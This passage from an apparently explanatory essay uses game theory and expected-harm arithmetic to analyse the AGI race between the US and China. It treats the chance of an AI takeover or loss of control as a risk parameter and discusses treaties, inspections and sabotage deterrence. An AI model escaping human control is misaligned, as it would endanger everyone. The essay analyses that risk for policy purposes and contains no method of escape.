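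The missile gap is an imperfect analogy for AI today. American analysts imagined Soviet missiles, but anyone can download Chinese models and see that they are only months behind the best American ones. China's intentions are much less clear. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the tight controls on technology that marked the nuclear race, and note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. But China could get close to AGI without an official sprint because its companies want to compete, and the state could then take over their work.

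Belfield's warning applies even less to the race among American companies, which are plainly trying to beat one another.

The earlier comparison shows why he thinks information about rivals is so valuable. Suppose w is 1 and there is an even chance that the hostile actor is sprinting. If a careful developer slows down, the hostile actor has a 0.4 chance of arriving first if it is sprinting and no chance otherwise. Without knowing which is true, the developer should race, because the expected harm is 0.30 from racing and 0.32 from slowing down. If the developer finds out first, it can race only against a sprinting rival, which lowers the expected harm to about 0.23. Good intelligence would therefore reduce expected harm by about 0.07, while choosing the better policy without it reduces harm by only 0.02.

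### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. Critics of racing think the situation is closer to a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, but should settle for a rabbit if the other might go after one.

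Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and adjust them after each part of their argument. The table shows one side's payoffs.

| Stage of the argument | Only this side races | Neither races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
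| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

They say that only the order of the numbers matters. The last row is a stag hunt, because a side that expects its rival to hold back gets 5 by also holding back and only 3 by racing. The many dangers they list don't create the stag hunt. In the second row, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. But they count those dangers only when both sides race, and a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. Subtracting a point for that too would produce a stag hunt by the third row, without any extra benefit from cooperation.

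Even in the last row, a side that is sure its rival will race does better by racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, partly because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. They think nobody can be sure that a rival will race, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

The philosophy teacher who replied to Ash shows where one game turns into the other. Let W be the value of winning with an aligned AGI, and suppose losing is as bad as winning is good. Let D be how bad it is if the winner loses control, and d the chance of that. If neither side builds AGI, nothing changes and both get zero. A side that builds it while its rival holds back can expect

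(1 − d) × W − d × D

If this is positive, the side should build AGI even though its rival has stopped, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, the side would rather stop too, and the game is a stag hunt. The crossover is at

d = W / (W + D)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 50%, which is about Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, it is 1%. So Ash's figure assumes that the end of humanity is no worse than victory is good. Some company leaders might come close to weighing the two equally because, as a commenter pointed out, superintelligence could let people live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

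The worse it is to lose, the more trust an agreement needs, although the crossover stays the same because nobody can lose to a rival that has stopped. If d is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, then with the same payoffs, stopping is better when the rival is at least 44% likely to stop. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 62%. Just above the crossover, a side needs to be almost certain that its rival will stop. Aschenbrenner's fear that someone would break a treaty is therefore reasonable for moderate levels of danger, even in a stag hunt.

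Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that the more dangerous the race, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will hold back, so inspections don't have to be perfect. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each side should hold back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

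Inspections still have to show that a country is keeping its promise without revealing military secrets, and political scientists who study arms control think this difficulty is a main reason such treaties are rare. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary AI, which would make inspection easier. That looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies closest to AGI are approaching it by improving the models they sell. Katzke and Futerman also concede that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power.

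Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed relying on threats instead, with each country ready to sabotage any rival project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but worry that if projects became hard to hack, the only threat left would be to bomb them.

In practice, the game depends on what leaders believe about d. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI. Trump has dismissed such fears as a hoax. If one leader thinks the risk is 20% and the other thinks it is 1%, the first might be willing to stop while the second wants to win. Persuading the second leader that the danger is real might do more to bring about an agreement than better inspections would.

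### Misuse against loss of control

The value of w in the earlier comparison combines two dangers. A hostile actor might lose control of its AGI, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone. If c is the chance that it loses control, and v is how bad its rule would be compared with a catastrophe, then

w = c + (1 − c) × v

The next table compares two people who have the same information about the hostile actor's progress. All the numbers are invented.

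| | Mainly fears misuse | Mainly fears loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer's risk if it races | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Careful developer's risk if it slows down | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Hostile actor's chance of losing control (c) | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| How bad its rule would be (v) | 1 | 0.25 |
| How bad it is if the hostile actor wins (w) | 1 | 0.70 |
| Slowing down is better while q is below | 0.03 | 0.56 |

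If both put q at 0.2, the first will want to race and the second will want to slow down. Better measurements of Chinese models probably won't resolve their disagreement, because their cutoffs are so far apart. They would make more progress by discussing how hard alignment is and how bad the hostile actor's rule would be.

Some people fear both that a hostile actor will reach AGI first and that AGI will be dangerous whoever builds it. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, a military writer urges the "Free World" to win the race and also to avert the risks that any winner would face. But these aims conflict whenever a precaution takes time, so a government that adopted both would still need to decide roughly how much danger to accept to stay ahead.

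The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice when scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite a Cold War slogan that expresses the opposite attitude, "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

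The value of v depends heavily on how long a hostile actor's rule would last. People eventually recovered from the dictatorships of the twentieth century, so a few decades of tyranny would be terrible but far better than extinction, and v would be low. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, which would put v much closer to 1. But if he is right, a dictatorship that began inside the winning American company or government could be just as permanent, and racing does nothing to prevent that.
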